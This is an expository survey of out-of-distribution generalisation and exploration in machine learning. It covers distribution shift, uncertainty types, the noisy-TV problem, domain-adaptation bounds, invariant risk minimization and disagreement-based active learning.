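# Exploring Outside the Training Distribution: What Separates Productive Search from Noise

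## What it means to leave the training data

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that a computer fits to examples. It usually works well on new cases that resemble those examples and much less reliably on cases that do not. Yet people often want to use models for unfamiliar cases. A chemist may want a molecule that nobody has made, and a robotics engineer may want a robot that can cope with a building it has never entered. Exploration outside the training distribution is the search for useful knowledge or solutions in regions that the data did not cover. Most of what a system can find there is worthless, so the central problem is to tell useful novelty from noise, preferably before spending time and money on tests.

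### Distribution, support and shift

A model's *training distribution* is the probability distribution that produced its training examples. It gives common kinds of input a high probability and rare kinds a low one. Its *support* is roughly the set of inputs it can produce (more exactly, the smallest closed set with probability 1).

Suppose that each input is a single number between 0 and 10, and that the probability density falls linearly from its maximum at 0 to zero at 10. The chance that an example lands between 9 and 10 is then 1 in 100, and a training set of a hundred examples has a 37% chance of containing none there. The point 9.5 is unlikely but inside the support, so a large enough sample would eventually include examples near it. The point 12 is outside the support, so even a billion examples would include none from its neighbourhood.

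Some distributions have no clear edge. A bell curve has the whole number line as its support, so strictly speaking no number lies outside it. But the chance of a draw more than ten standard deviations from the mean is about $1.5 \times 10^{-23}$, so for practical purposes such a point is outside the distribution.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the training distribution and the distribution a model encounters in use. Data from any distribution other than the training distribution are *out-of-distribution*, or OOD. A shift can stay within the support of the training distribution. In the simulations of *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025), the training functions have random coefficients between −1 and 1. Test coefficients between 0 and 1 are a shift within the support, while those between 1 and 2 fall outside it. The inputs may also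 stay the same while the right answers change, as when familiar symptoms begin to point to a new virus. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, calls this concept shift and distinguishes it from covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the rule linking them to answers does not.

When these terms are used loosely, tests within the training distribution can be mistaken for evidence of generalisation beyond it. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026), a review of models that predict when machines will fail, found that most of its field's evidence for generalisation comes from conditions that the training data already spanned. Hardly any study had aimed at genuinely new conditions or machines. The review also notes that simulated data widen the training distribution, so a model that improves after training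 on them may have improved only because it saw more cases.

A model can become much less accurate outside its training data. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to infer a straight line from exact points on it. The coefficients of the training lines lay between −1 and 1. The mean squared error was 0.000009 on new lines from that range, 0.04 when the range was twice as wide, and 27 when it was ten times as wide. Always answering zero would have given an error of about 44 on the widest range. The points still determined each line completely, and ordinary least squares still recovered it exactly.

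### Interpolation and extrapolation

Interpolation usually means estimating between known points, and extrapolation means estimating beyond them. With one input variable, the known range runs from the lowest training example to the highest. For several variables, *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the examples, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around nails in a board. Estimating at a new point is interpolation if the point lies inside the hull and extrapolation if it lies outside.

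The hull and the support differ. If the highest of a hundred examples from the sloping distribution above is 9, then 9.5 lies outside the hull but inside the support. If training examples come only from 0 to 4 and from 6 to 10, then 5 lies inside the hull but outside the support.

With many variables, the hull stops being a useful boundary. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that, for points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, the chance of a new point landing in the hull goes to zero as $d$ grows, unless the number of examples exceeds $2^{d/2}/d$. For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion examples. They found the same decline in real images. With 10 randomly chosen features from a trained image network, between 90% and 95% of test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 30 features, the share was 14% for a set of handwritten digits and 1% or less for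 two sets of photographs. Since such networks classify new images well, they concluded that hull membership is a poor guide to whether a model will generalise.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputed part of this. He found that in the last hidden layer of typical networks, where the network has already reorganised its input, most test images lay inside the hull. But he too found hull membership the wrong criterion, because closeness to training examples tracked accuracy better. That favours a looser usage, in which interpolation means predicting with training examples nearby and extrapolation means predicting with few or none. What counts as nearby then depends on how one describes the input. Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, give the example of a person who has only ever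 seen a cow in a pasture and recognises it on a beach, where most of the pixels are new but the animal is familiar.

### Predicting without feedback and exploring with it

In an unfamiliar region, a system may have to give an answer with no way to find out whether it was right, or it may be able to try something, see what happens and try again. Only the second is *exploration*, which means choosing inputs, actions or candidates in order to learn from their outcomes.

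Zhao proves a limit on prediction without feedback. If the training distribution gives a region zero probability, two worlds can agree everywhere else and have opposite answers at every point in that region. Both worlds produce the same training data, so a learner will make the same predictions in both, and each prediction in the region that is right in one world is wrong in the other. Neither more data from the old distribution nor a larger model can help. The learner needs an assumption about how the region relates to the rest. For the cow, Kong and colleagues assume that the unfamiliar part of the picture is irrelevant to the label.

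Feedback helps because a single trial inside the region would distinguish the two worlds. But real problems have many more than two candidate worlds, and trials take time and money, so the question is where to run them. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) describes exploration as evaluating options that a search can already reach but whose value is uncertain. It reserves "discovery" for steps that widen what the search can express or reach.

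### Two kinds of uncertainty

Whether a trial is worth running depends on why its outcome is uncertain. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from randomness in the process itself, and more data cannot reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the example of a fair coin flip, which studying the coin further does not make more predictable. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Their example is someone who knows no Swahili guessing whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". The odds are even, as with the coin, but a dictionary would show that it means "head". *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) cautions that what is reducible depends on what one defines as knowledge.

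A numerical example shows the difference. If heads is 1 and tails is 0, the best guess for a fair coin is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 however the coin lands, on the first toss and on the thousandth. For a sealed box that is equally likely to contain a 0 or a 1, the best first guess is also 0.5, with the same squared error, but after one look inside, the error is zero on every later guess.

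Most real processes mix the two. Consider a bent coin whose chance of heads, $p$, could with equal probability be anything from 0 to 1. After $n$ tosses the best guess for the next one is the number of heads plus one, divided by $n + 2$, and the expected squared error is

$$\frac{1}{6} + \frac{1}{6(n+2)}.$$

The constant 1/6 is the average of $p(1-p)$, the randomness that would remain even if we knew $p$. The other term is the epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks with every toss.

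| Expected squared error | No looks | 1 look | 10 looks | 100 looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Bent coin, bias unknown | 0.250 | 0.222 | 0.181 | 0.168 |
| Constant in a sealed box | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three start at the same error, so a system that looks only at how wrong its first guess was has no basis for choosing among them.

### The noisy television

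In a well-known thought experiment about the effects of this mistake, an engineer gives a robot an exploration bonus, an extra reward for trying what is new or uncertain. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) study a version in which the bonus is the robot's surprise, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that its model gave to what it then observed. At first this works well. Unvisited rooms are hard to predict, so the robot goes there, and as its model of a room improves, the bonus shrinks and the robot moves on.

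Then someone installs a television that shows only static. Say the screen has 100 by 100 pixels, each black or white with equal chance. Even a perfect model can give each possible frame a probability of only $2^{-10{,}000}$, so every frame brings 10,000 bits of surprise, the millionth as much as the first. The rooms become less surprising as the robot learns them, so it ends up watching static forever. Burda and colleagues give the general result that the expected bonus under a perfect model equals the entropy of the next observation (its average surprise), which draws the agent to whatever is most random. Researchers have since built such televisions into simulated mazes to test the effect.

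Rewarding novelty instead of surprise does no better here, because static almost never repeats a frame. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) raises the same objection to searching for novelty alone.

The problem long predates its name. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces it to work that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991, a year after he first used prediction error as a reward. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he compared an agent that sits in the dark with one that faces a screen of white noise. Darkness is entirely predictable and white noise is completely unpredictable, but he calls both boring because neither gives the observer anything to get better at.

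A source can trap an agent without being truly random. Burda and colleagues point out that a weak learning algorithm, too simple a model or a partial view of the surroundings can have the same effect as randomness. For example, an encrypted message follows from its text and key by a fixed rule, but to a learner without the key it is effectively random noise.

### Productive and noisy exploration

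Exploration is *productive* when its outcomes improve later predictions or yield better solutions, and *noisy* when they do neither. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) sets a similar standard for systems meant to learn indefinitely, requiring that they continually acquire enough useful information about their environment to keep improving their performance.

A trial can fail and still be productive, as when an experiment rules out a promising hypothesis. A productive trial can also stop being productive once the learner knows its result. For example, someone who has already looked inside a sealed box learns nothing by opening it again. Whether a region is worth exploring therefore depends on both the region and what the learner already knows.

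When nothing guides the search, noise is by far the more likely result. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, but fewer than $2^{n-10}$ descriptions that are more than ten bits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand contains enough pattern to be shortened by that much. A system that draws strings at random will almost always draw ones with no regularity to learn.

Unfamiliar parts of the real world are easier to search than this, because the laws of physics hold there too. But a useful result often requires a long run of correct choices. In a chain of $N$ steps with two possible moves at each, where one wrong move ruins the attempt and the only reward is at the end, an agent that moves at random succeeds with probability $2^{-N}$. *Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a lower bound on the order of $2^N$ for the number of attempts before the first reward, and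 in its tests a purely random agent solved a chain of length 11 within 5,000 attempts. A chain of length 20 would take about a million. On a similar chain, *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) shows that an optimistic agent, which treats untried moves as promising until it learns otherwise, finds the best route within $N$ attempts, or at most 20 for a chain of length 20.

Optimism is a crude guide, and researchers disagree about what should replace it. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, argue that a model can get beyond its data only by assuming some structure, because many rules fit the same data but make different predictions outside it. Others would search wherever uncertainty can be reduced. *Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning Foundations, Frameworks, and Future Direction* (2025) describes this as maximising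 information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty after seeing an outcome. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, would reward learning progress, the fall in a model's prediction error after it trains on new observations. Advocates of diversity ignore the goal altogether. For example, the pure novelty search described in *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) collects solutions for how much they differ from earlier ones. A fifth group has little confidence in any forecast of what will prove useful, so it tries a great many candidates and keeps those that pass a test.

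## The view that extrapolation depends on structure assumed in advance

Training data cannot distinguish Zhao's two worlds, so something else has to link the known region to the unknown one. Formal accounts of OOD generalisation define possible links and derive how far each one supports extrapolation. They support the view that a model's success beyond its data depends on structure that someone assumed in advance.

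### Assuming that the shift is small

Shai Ben-David and co-authors (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, studied a classifier that learns from one distribution, the source $S$, and then has to work on another, the target $T$. For every yes-or-no classifier $h$ in a family $H$, they proved that

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) + \lambda.$$

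Here $\epsilon_S(h)$ and $\epsilon_T(h)$ are the shares of source and target cases that $h$ gets wrong. The middle term measures how much the two distributions differ, based on disagreements between members of the family $H$. Two members may disagree on different shares of source and target inputs, and $\tfrac{1}{2} d_{H\Delta H}$ is the largest gap between those shares for any pair. It lies between 0 and 1. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single member of $H$ achieves.

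To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves $\lambda$. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target is at most $\tfrac{1}{2} d_{H\Delta H}$ higher than on the source, and on the source they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

A learner can estimate the first term from labelled source data and the second from unlabelled inputs from both distributions. But estimating $\lambda$ requires labels from the target, which a learner in an unfamiliar region does not have. It has to assume that $\lambda$ is small, meaning that one rule works on both distributions. Suppose the target has the same inputs as the source but every answer is reversed. The second term is then 0, $\lambda$ is 1, and a classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong every time on the target.

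Even with $\lambda = 0$, the bound is useless for a large shift. Suppose the classifiers are thresholds on a line, with source inputs between 0 and 1 and target inputs between 2 and 3. Thresholds at 1.5 and 3.5 agree on every source input and disagree on every target input, so the middle term is 1 and any target error satisfies the bound.

Bounds for numerical predictions also add a distance between the distributions to the error on the training distribution. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, point out that if the training inputs fill a unit cube in $d$ dimensions and the test inputs fill a cube whose sides are longer by $\delta$, the usual distance grows like $\delta\sqrt{d}$; more training data does not reduce it.

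### Assuming that some relations hold everywhere

Training data from several sources allow a different assumption. Arjovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed keeping only the relations that hold in every training environment. Their method looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the input for which one and the same final classifier $w$ is the best choice in each environment. If $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, the problem is

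$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{w'} R^e(w' \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested its method on images of handwritten digits that a model had to sort into low and high. It gave a quarter of the images the wrong label, so shape could predict the label only 75% of the time. It then added colour that matched the label in 80% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other, which made colour a better predictor than shape. Ordinary training relied on colour, and its accuracy fell to about 17% when colour matched the label in only 10% of test cases. Invariant training reached about 67%. Its constraint rules out relying on colour because colour is more reliable in one training environment than in the other, so no single classifier can make the best use of it in both.

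The method depends on that difference. If colour had matched the label in 85% of cases in both environments, it would have passed as an invariant relation. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that, in a linear model, the method needs more environments than there are dimensions of misleading features. With fewer, it can select a predictor that uses only the misleading features. In a nonlinear model, a predictor can come very close to meeting the constraint on the training environments and still behave like an ordinarily trained one in a test environment that is different enough. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that the practical version, which replaces the constraint with a penalty, can miss the invariant relation in very simple problems even with unlimited data, and may then generalise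 worse than ordinary training.

### One window and many continuations

Aguilar and colleagues consider the harder case of a single training environment, which they call a window. They call two processes $P_1$ and $P_2$ *observationally equivalent* on the window $W$ if the root-mean-square gap between them, averaged over the training distribution, is at most a small tolerance $\varepsilon_W$. Outside the window, the two may differ by any amount. For any finite window and any tolerance, there are infinitely many such processes.

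Suppose that one of the two produced $n$ noisy observations, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and that a test has to name which. For at least one of the processes, the chance that the test names it correctly is no more than

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{t_W}{2}\right), \qquad t_W = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon_W}{\sigma},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The proof has three steps:

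1. The lower of two success rates cannot exceed their average, so it is enough to bound the average.
2. For fixed inputs, the $n$ observations form a point in $n$-dimensional space, scattered around one of two centres. The best possible test picks the nearer centre. If the centres are a distance $s$ apart, it fails only when the noise along the line between them exceeds $s/2$, so it succeeds with probability $\Phi(s/2\sigma)$.
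3. Over random inputs, the average of $s^2$ is at most $n\varepsilon_W^2$. The success probability is a concave function of $s^2$, so averaging over inputs cannot lift it above $\Phi(\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon_W/2\sigma)$.

With 100 samples, noise of 0.1 and a gap of 0.01, $t_W$ is 1 and the cap is $\Phi(0.5)$, or about 69%, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Cross-validation, training loss and loss on held-out examples from the window all use the same kind of data, so the cap applies to them too.

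More data raises the cap, to practically 100% with 10,000 samples in the same example. Any two particular processes that differ inside the window can therefore be told apart with enough data. But there are always other pairs that differ by less, so no single sample size is enough to distinguish them all.

### The sine and the polynomial

The best-known example in this argument compares the sine function with its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial. They differ by at most 0.007 between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, but at $3\pi$ the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

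Aguilar and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers on noiseless values of $\sin x$ for $x$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, then tested it between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. They trained an identical network with the pair $(\sin x, \cos x)$ as input instead of $x$. They also tested two pretrained models without changing their weights: TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables, and TimesFM, which forecasts time series. The errors below are relative to the average size of the true values, so a model that always predicted zero would have an error of 100%.

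| Model and input | Error inside the window | Error outside, if the sine is true | Error outside, if the polynomial is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, raw $x$ | 0.3% | 155.9% | 100.6% |
| Network, sine and cosine | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| TabPFN, raw $x$ | 0.2% | 226.2% | 101.0% |
| TabPFN, sine and cosine | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| TimesFM, raw series | not reported | 8.9% | 99.8% |
| TimesFM, sine and cosine added | not reported | 1.0% | 99.8% |

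The two networks fit the window equally well, but outside it one has about 520 times the error of the other. The pair $(\sin x, \cos x)$ places every input on a circle, and inputs between $\pi$ and $3\pi$ land on the same circle as the training inputs, so a network using these features only has to interpolate. If the true function had been the polynomial, the same features would have failed almost completely.

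This shows what an assumption can do, but it is an easy case because one of the two features is the answer itself. It also doesn't illustrate the 69% kind of limit, because the data had no noise and were in principle enough to distinguish the sine from the polynomial. TimesFM is perhaps the more telling case, because it had no periodic feature in the raw run and its assumption came from pretraining. Given values from the polynomial instead, it still continued them roughly as a sine, with an error of 9.5% measured against the sine.

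### Sampling just past the boundary

If the candidates differ only outside the window, the cheapest way to separate them is to look slightly outside. Suppose that past the boundary the two processes diverge at a rate of at least $r$, and that a learner takes $n_V$ samples spread evenly over a strip of width $\delta$. Aguilar and colleagues prove that the best test on the strip succeeds with probability $\Phi(t_V/2)$, where

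$$t_V \ge \frac{r\,\delta\,\sqrt{n_V}}{\sqrt{3}\,\sigma}.$$

The $\sqrt{3}$ comes from averaging the square of a gap that grows linearly from zero. With 100 samples, noise of 0.1, a strip of width 0.2 and a divergence rate of 0.5, $t_V$ is at least 5.77 and the test succeeds about 99.8% of the time. With the same number of samples inside the window, it would succeed at most 69% of the time. A learner would need at least 3,300 samples inside the window to reach 99.8%, and about three in the strip to reach 69%.

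They also tried this for choosing features. In 300 trials with the sine function, a program picked among sine and cosine features, two sets of polynomial features and the raw input. It picked sine and cosine every time when it scored each option on a strip beyond the training data, but with cross-validation it picked them in 81.3% of trials and a polynomial in the rest. The difference persisted as the noise rose from 0.001 to 1.

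Sampling a strip past the boundary connects generalisation to exploration, because the learner goes there to get feedback. That feedback can only distinguish candidates that differ within the strip, so it can't rule out a process that behaves like the sine there and diverges further out. Sampling the strip therefore moves the boundary outward, and the learner again needs an assumption about whatever lies beyond it. The formula also assumes that the right process is among the candidates.

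### How far smoothness reaches

Adcock and colleagues ask how far a learner can extrapolate without a known formula, assuming only that the function is *holomorphic*, meaning that it extends to complex inputs and has a derivative there. Sines, exponentials and polynomials are holomorphic everywhere, and $1/(x+3)$ is holomorphic away from $-3$. The values of such a function on even a short interval determine it throughout the connected region where it is holomorphic, so perfect data would leave only one continuation. But the continuation is unstable, because a tiny error in the data is enough to replace the sine with its Taylor polynomial, which is also holomorphic.

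For one variable, suppose the training inputs lie between $-1$ and 1 and the learner fits a polynomial of degree $n$ to predict as far out as $\omega$. Let $\zeta = \omega + \sqrt{\omega^2 - 1}$, and let $\rho$ measure how far the function stays holomorphic around the training interval. The error of a well-chosen polynomial shrinks roughly as $n(\zeta/\rho)^n$, but errors in the data can grow by a factor of up to about $n\zeta^n$. If the nearest singularity is at 2.125 and the learner predicts out to 1.25, then $\rho = 4$ and $\zeta = 2$. At degree 20, the polynomial's own error is around 0.00002, but data errors can grow by a factor of about 20 million. A lower degree amplifies data errors less but fits the function less accurately. With the best stable compromise, the error falls as a power of the amount of data instead of exponentially.

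With many variables, learning is that slow even inside the training region, so stability can come at little extra cost. Adcock and colleagues call this a blessing of high dimensionality. They give each variable $i$ a roughness $b_i$, which is small when the function is very smooth in that variable, and the whole function a budget $\varepsilon$. A learner can predict stably anywhere in a box with half-widths $\omega_i$ if

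$$\sum_i b_i\left(\zeta(\omega_i)^{2/p-1} - 1\right) < \varepsilon$$

for some $p$ between 0 and 1, and if the terms $b_i\,\zeta(\omega_i)^{2/p-1}$ also die away fast enough. The error after $m$ samples then falls roughly as $m^{1-1/p}$ for any test distribution inside the box, apart from logarithmic factors and a term for noise. For $p = 1/2$ it falls as $1/m$. If the roughnesses add up to a seventh of the budget, the condition becomes $\zeta < 2$, so the box can reach 25% beyond the training data in every direction at once.

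The experiments went better than the theory guarantees. For one test function of 32 variables, the condition stops guaranteeing any improvement at $\omega = 1.343$, but the error of polynomial fits kept falling with more data at 1.6 and 1.8. When ordinary neural networks learned a seven-variable model of a piston, their error fell as $m^{-0.44}$ inside the training region and $m^{-0.21}$ out to 1.4. The theorem covers a learner that must be given the box in advance and is impractical to compute, and the practical learners in the experiments have no guarantee. Holomorphy also rules out any function with a kink or a jump, and data from inside the window cannot show that there is no jump outside it.

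### Mechanisms that a network represents exactly

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes a representation *structurally equivalent* to the mechanism that produced the data. This means that the representation's parts and operations correspond to those of the mechanism and preserve the mechanism's relations for every admissible input.

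The main evidence concerns networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network computes a function made of straight pieces, and the outermost pieces go on forever. If the target is $|x|$, which has two straight pieces, a network trained on inputs from both sides of the corner matches it almost perfectly at any distance. If the target is $x^2$ and the training inputs lie between $-3$ and 3, the network's output continues beyond 3 with a slope of about 6. It gives about 27 at $x = 6$, where the answer is 36, and about 591 at $x = 100$, where the answer is 10,000. Networks with other activation functions also failed, but in different ways. The output of a network of sigmoid units levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

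Being able to represent the target is not enough either. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but it will not continue the pattern after training on three. The success on $|x|$ serves as a control, because a lack of data or computing power should make extrapolation fail for both $|x|$ and $x^2$.

Taken literally, the claim conflicts with the results on holomorphic functions. A polynomial is not structurally equivalent to $1/(x+3)$, yet it can approximate that function beyond the training data with an error that shrinks as data accumulate. Rocha and colleagues would answer that their criterion requires exactness, not just high accuracy. They write that a system of fitted approximations would refute them only if it agreed exactly with the target under a shift chosen by an adversary. That defence makes the criterion hard to refute but less relevant to an engineer who needs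 1% accuracy slightly outside the data.

The criterion matters more over long distances and long chains of steps. A fitted step always adds some error, which later steps can enlarge, while an exact step adds none. If each step in a chain of 20 doubles the error it receives and adds 0.0001, the final error can exceed 100.

### Physical laws and symmetries

In the natural sciences, people often know a good deal about the mechanism before they collect any data. Anima Anandkumar, a computer scientist at Caltech, starts from this point in *How Do We Build AI to Push the Frontiers of Scientific Discovery?* (2026). She argues that purely data-driven models extrapolate poorly and are usually overconfident when they do, and that some of their early discoveries may owe more to luck or to closeness to the training data. She proposes building known physics into the models, chiefly governing equations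 and symmetries, which also makes it possible to check a proposed design before running an experiment.

Researchers can build an equation into a network's training objective. For instance, a cooling cup of coffee roughly obeys $dT/dt = -k(T - T_{\text{room}})$. If a network predicts the coffee's temperature, the objective can penalize predictions that break this equation, so the equation constrains the network even at times when nobody took a measurement. Researchers can also build a symmetry into the architecture, so that rotating the input rotates the output in the same way whatever the weights are.

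Her main example is FourCastNet, a weather model that her team trained on about 50,000 samples, mostly to predict six hours ahead. It still stays stable when it runs on its own output for months or years of simulated weather. Anandkumar attributes this to an architecture that respects the geometry of a sphere. Models that treat the globe as a rectangle build up distortions near the poles and eventually break down. Her explanation is plausible, but she is writing about her own system, and the essay reports no experiment that isolates the effect of the architecture. She also notes that the training data already combined observations with a physical model, which may account for part of the result. She concedes that some AI weather models miss "gray swans", storms so extreme that the training set contains none, and that protein-structure predictions get worse for proteins unlike those in the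 training data.

A small experiment by Rocha and colleagues shows that a built-in symmetry can help with one kind of extrapolation but not another. The target function depended only on distance from a centre, falling off as the inverse square of that distance. Networks built to treat all directions alike had an error of 0.049 on familiar inputs and 0.046 at angles absent from training. At unfamiliar distances, which the symmetry does not constrain, their error was 4.88, compared with 2.42 for networks with no built-in symmetry.

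Physical structure sometimes helps for a simpler reason than being true. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network to spot tumours in tissue images from three hospitals and tested it on a fourth that stained its samples differently. At the new hospital, the network had a 0.754 chance of ranking a random tumour image above a random normal one. Correcting the colours with a physical model of how dyes absorb light raised this to 0.984, and standardising each image's colours without any physics raised it to 0.987. The improvement came from removing the difference in colour, and the law of light absorption was one way to do that.

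### Where the right structure comes from

If success depends on assuming the right structure, then someone must already know that structure, and in a truly unknown region perhaps nobody does. Rocha and colleagues accept much of this. In every success they examined, a person had supplied the structure. They add that such structure does not accumulate, since a network that is given rotational symmetry does not also gain the inverse-square law.

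Critics complain that hand-made assumptions build in the answer. Defenders of assumed structure reply that a neural network has assumptions too. A network with more parameters than data points has infinitely many weight settings that fit the data perfectly but give different predictions elsewhere. The architecture, the optimiser, the starting weights and the stopping time determine which setting training reaches. None of these comes from the data, and they are harder to inspect than a written list of assumptions. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks data alone is enough, but it does not help someone who has to choose a structure for a region that nobody has studied.

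One response is to let a program search for the structure. Rocha and colleagues gave a search program 1,200 points from $\sin(x^2 + y^2)$ and a fixed set of mathematical operations, and it recovered the formula to within rounding error. When they removed sine from the set, the best formulas it found were all within 4% of one another and fitted poorly, which was at least a sign that something was wrong. A person therefore still has to choose the operations, but no longer has to work out how to combine them. The number of possible formulas also grows exponentially with their length, and such programs still fail to recover many known equations.

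Putting the ingredients inside a neural network and relying on ordinary training works less well. Aguilar and colleagues trained sequence models on labels that repeat with a fixed period. Models given the exact period made almost no errors beyond the training length, but models that could have learned the period generally did not, even though some could express it.

A looser assumption can allow extrapolation further from the data, but it may not fit a given case. In *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026) aim to predict the effect of drug combinations from tests of single drugs. Their model is the sum of a separate effect for each drug and an interaction of the form $g(\beta^\top x + h(\varepsilon))$, where $x$ holds the doses and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Because the noise is added before $g$ is applied, it acts like a small random change in dose, so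 the scatter of responses to a single drug gives information about stronger combined doses. They prove that, under further conditions on the shapes of these functions, single-drug data determine the response to every combination within the tested dose ranges.

On one large screen of how drugs affect cell survival, Šola and colleagues' method had a mean squared error of 1.045, against 1.675 for a neural model that assumes drugs do not interact. On another such screen the neural model did better, with 0.731 against 0.820. Šola and colleagues remark that training data of this kind do not readily show whether one has chosen the right number of interactions, and that results on actual combinations are a better guide. The learner therefore has to test combinations, just as it has to sample the strip past the boundary.

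### Why correct features do not suffice

A model can fail to extrapolate even when a person gives it the right features. Aguilar and colleagues predicted the orbital periods of planets around other stars, training on 1,881 planets within half the Earth–Sun distance of their star and testing on 481 farther out. Kepler's third law is linear in the logarithms of distance and stellar mass. Linear regression on those logarithms had an error of 3.8% on the distant planets and came within 0.01 of the theoretical exponents. A neural network given the same logarithms had an error of 60.9%, not much better than the 79.0% of a network given raw inputs. The distant planets were still outside the training range after the inputs were converted to logarithms, and the network did not extend the linear relationship to them.

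The model therefore has to suit the features, and it also needs enough examples to cover the feature space. In an artificial problem with $d$ periodic variables, the researchers found that even a model with exactly the right features needed about $4^d$ samples, which is 256 for four variables and about a million for ten.

Features that are only partly right can make extrapolation better or worse than using no special features. In the same problem, the error outside the training region was 0.008 with exact features, 0.258 with features whose frequency was off by 10%, and 0.554 with raw inputs, so a slightly wrong assumption was still better than none. But when four variables acted together and only some of them received the correct treatment, the error was between 0.503 and 0.599, compared with 0.353 with no special features. The wrong frequency could not be detected from the error inside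 the training region, which was 0.004 with the wrong frequency and 0.008 with the right one.

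## The view that search should go where uncertainty can be reduced

A learner that cannot justify any single assumption about an unfamiliar region can work with several at once. In the Bayesian approach, it gives a probability to each model it considers plausible and revises these probabilities as data arrive. If two models fit the training data equally well, like the sine and its Taylor polynomial, a trial at a point where they disagree would favour one of them. A trial where all the models make the same prediction would leave their probabilities unchanged, however surprising the outcome. On this view, search should go where plausible models disagree.

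### A score for disagreement

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, derived a widely used score for choosing such trials. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown parameters of the model, $D$ for the data so far and $y$ for the outcome of a trial at $x$. The most informative trial is the one with the largest expected drop in the entropy $H$ of the parameters:

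$$H[\theta \mid D] - \mathbb{E}_y\, H[\theta \mid y, x, D].$$

This is slow to compute directly, because the learner has to update its beliefs for every possible outcome of every candidate trial. The entropy of thousands of parameters is also hard to estimate. But the expected drop is the mutual information between $\theta$ and $y$, which is symmetric: $y$ would reveal as much about $\theta$ as $\theta$ would reveal about $y$. The score therefore also equals

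$$H[y \mid x, D] - \mathbb{E}_\theta\, H[y \mid x, \theta],$$

which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Houlsby and colleagues named the method BALD, for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement.

Exact Bayesian calculations are infeasible for large neural networks, so researchers often train several models for the same task, called an *ensemble*, and treat them as equally probable candidates. The table shows how to calculate the score for an ensemble of two models that each predict the probability of a "yes". A prediction of $p$ has an entropy of $-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits.

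| Predictions of the two members | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 90% and 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |
| 90% and 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 100% and 0% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The original formula gives the same answer when one member predicts 90% and the other 10%. Before the trial, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which member is right. After a "yes", the first member is 90% probable and the second 10%, and after a "no" these probabilities are reversed. Either way, 0.47 bits remain, so the trial removes 0.53 bits.

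The fair coin, the bent coin and the sealed box all started with the same squared error, but the first look scores 0 bits for the fair coin, 0.28 for the bent coin and 1 for the box. After ten tosses of the bent coin, the next toss scores about 0.06 bits on average. Television static scores 0 once every member gives each pixel an even chance of being black or white, even though each frame is still surprising. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) describes this kind of search as seeking "exactly the surprise the model can explain away".

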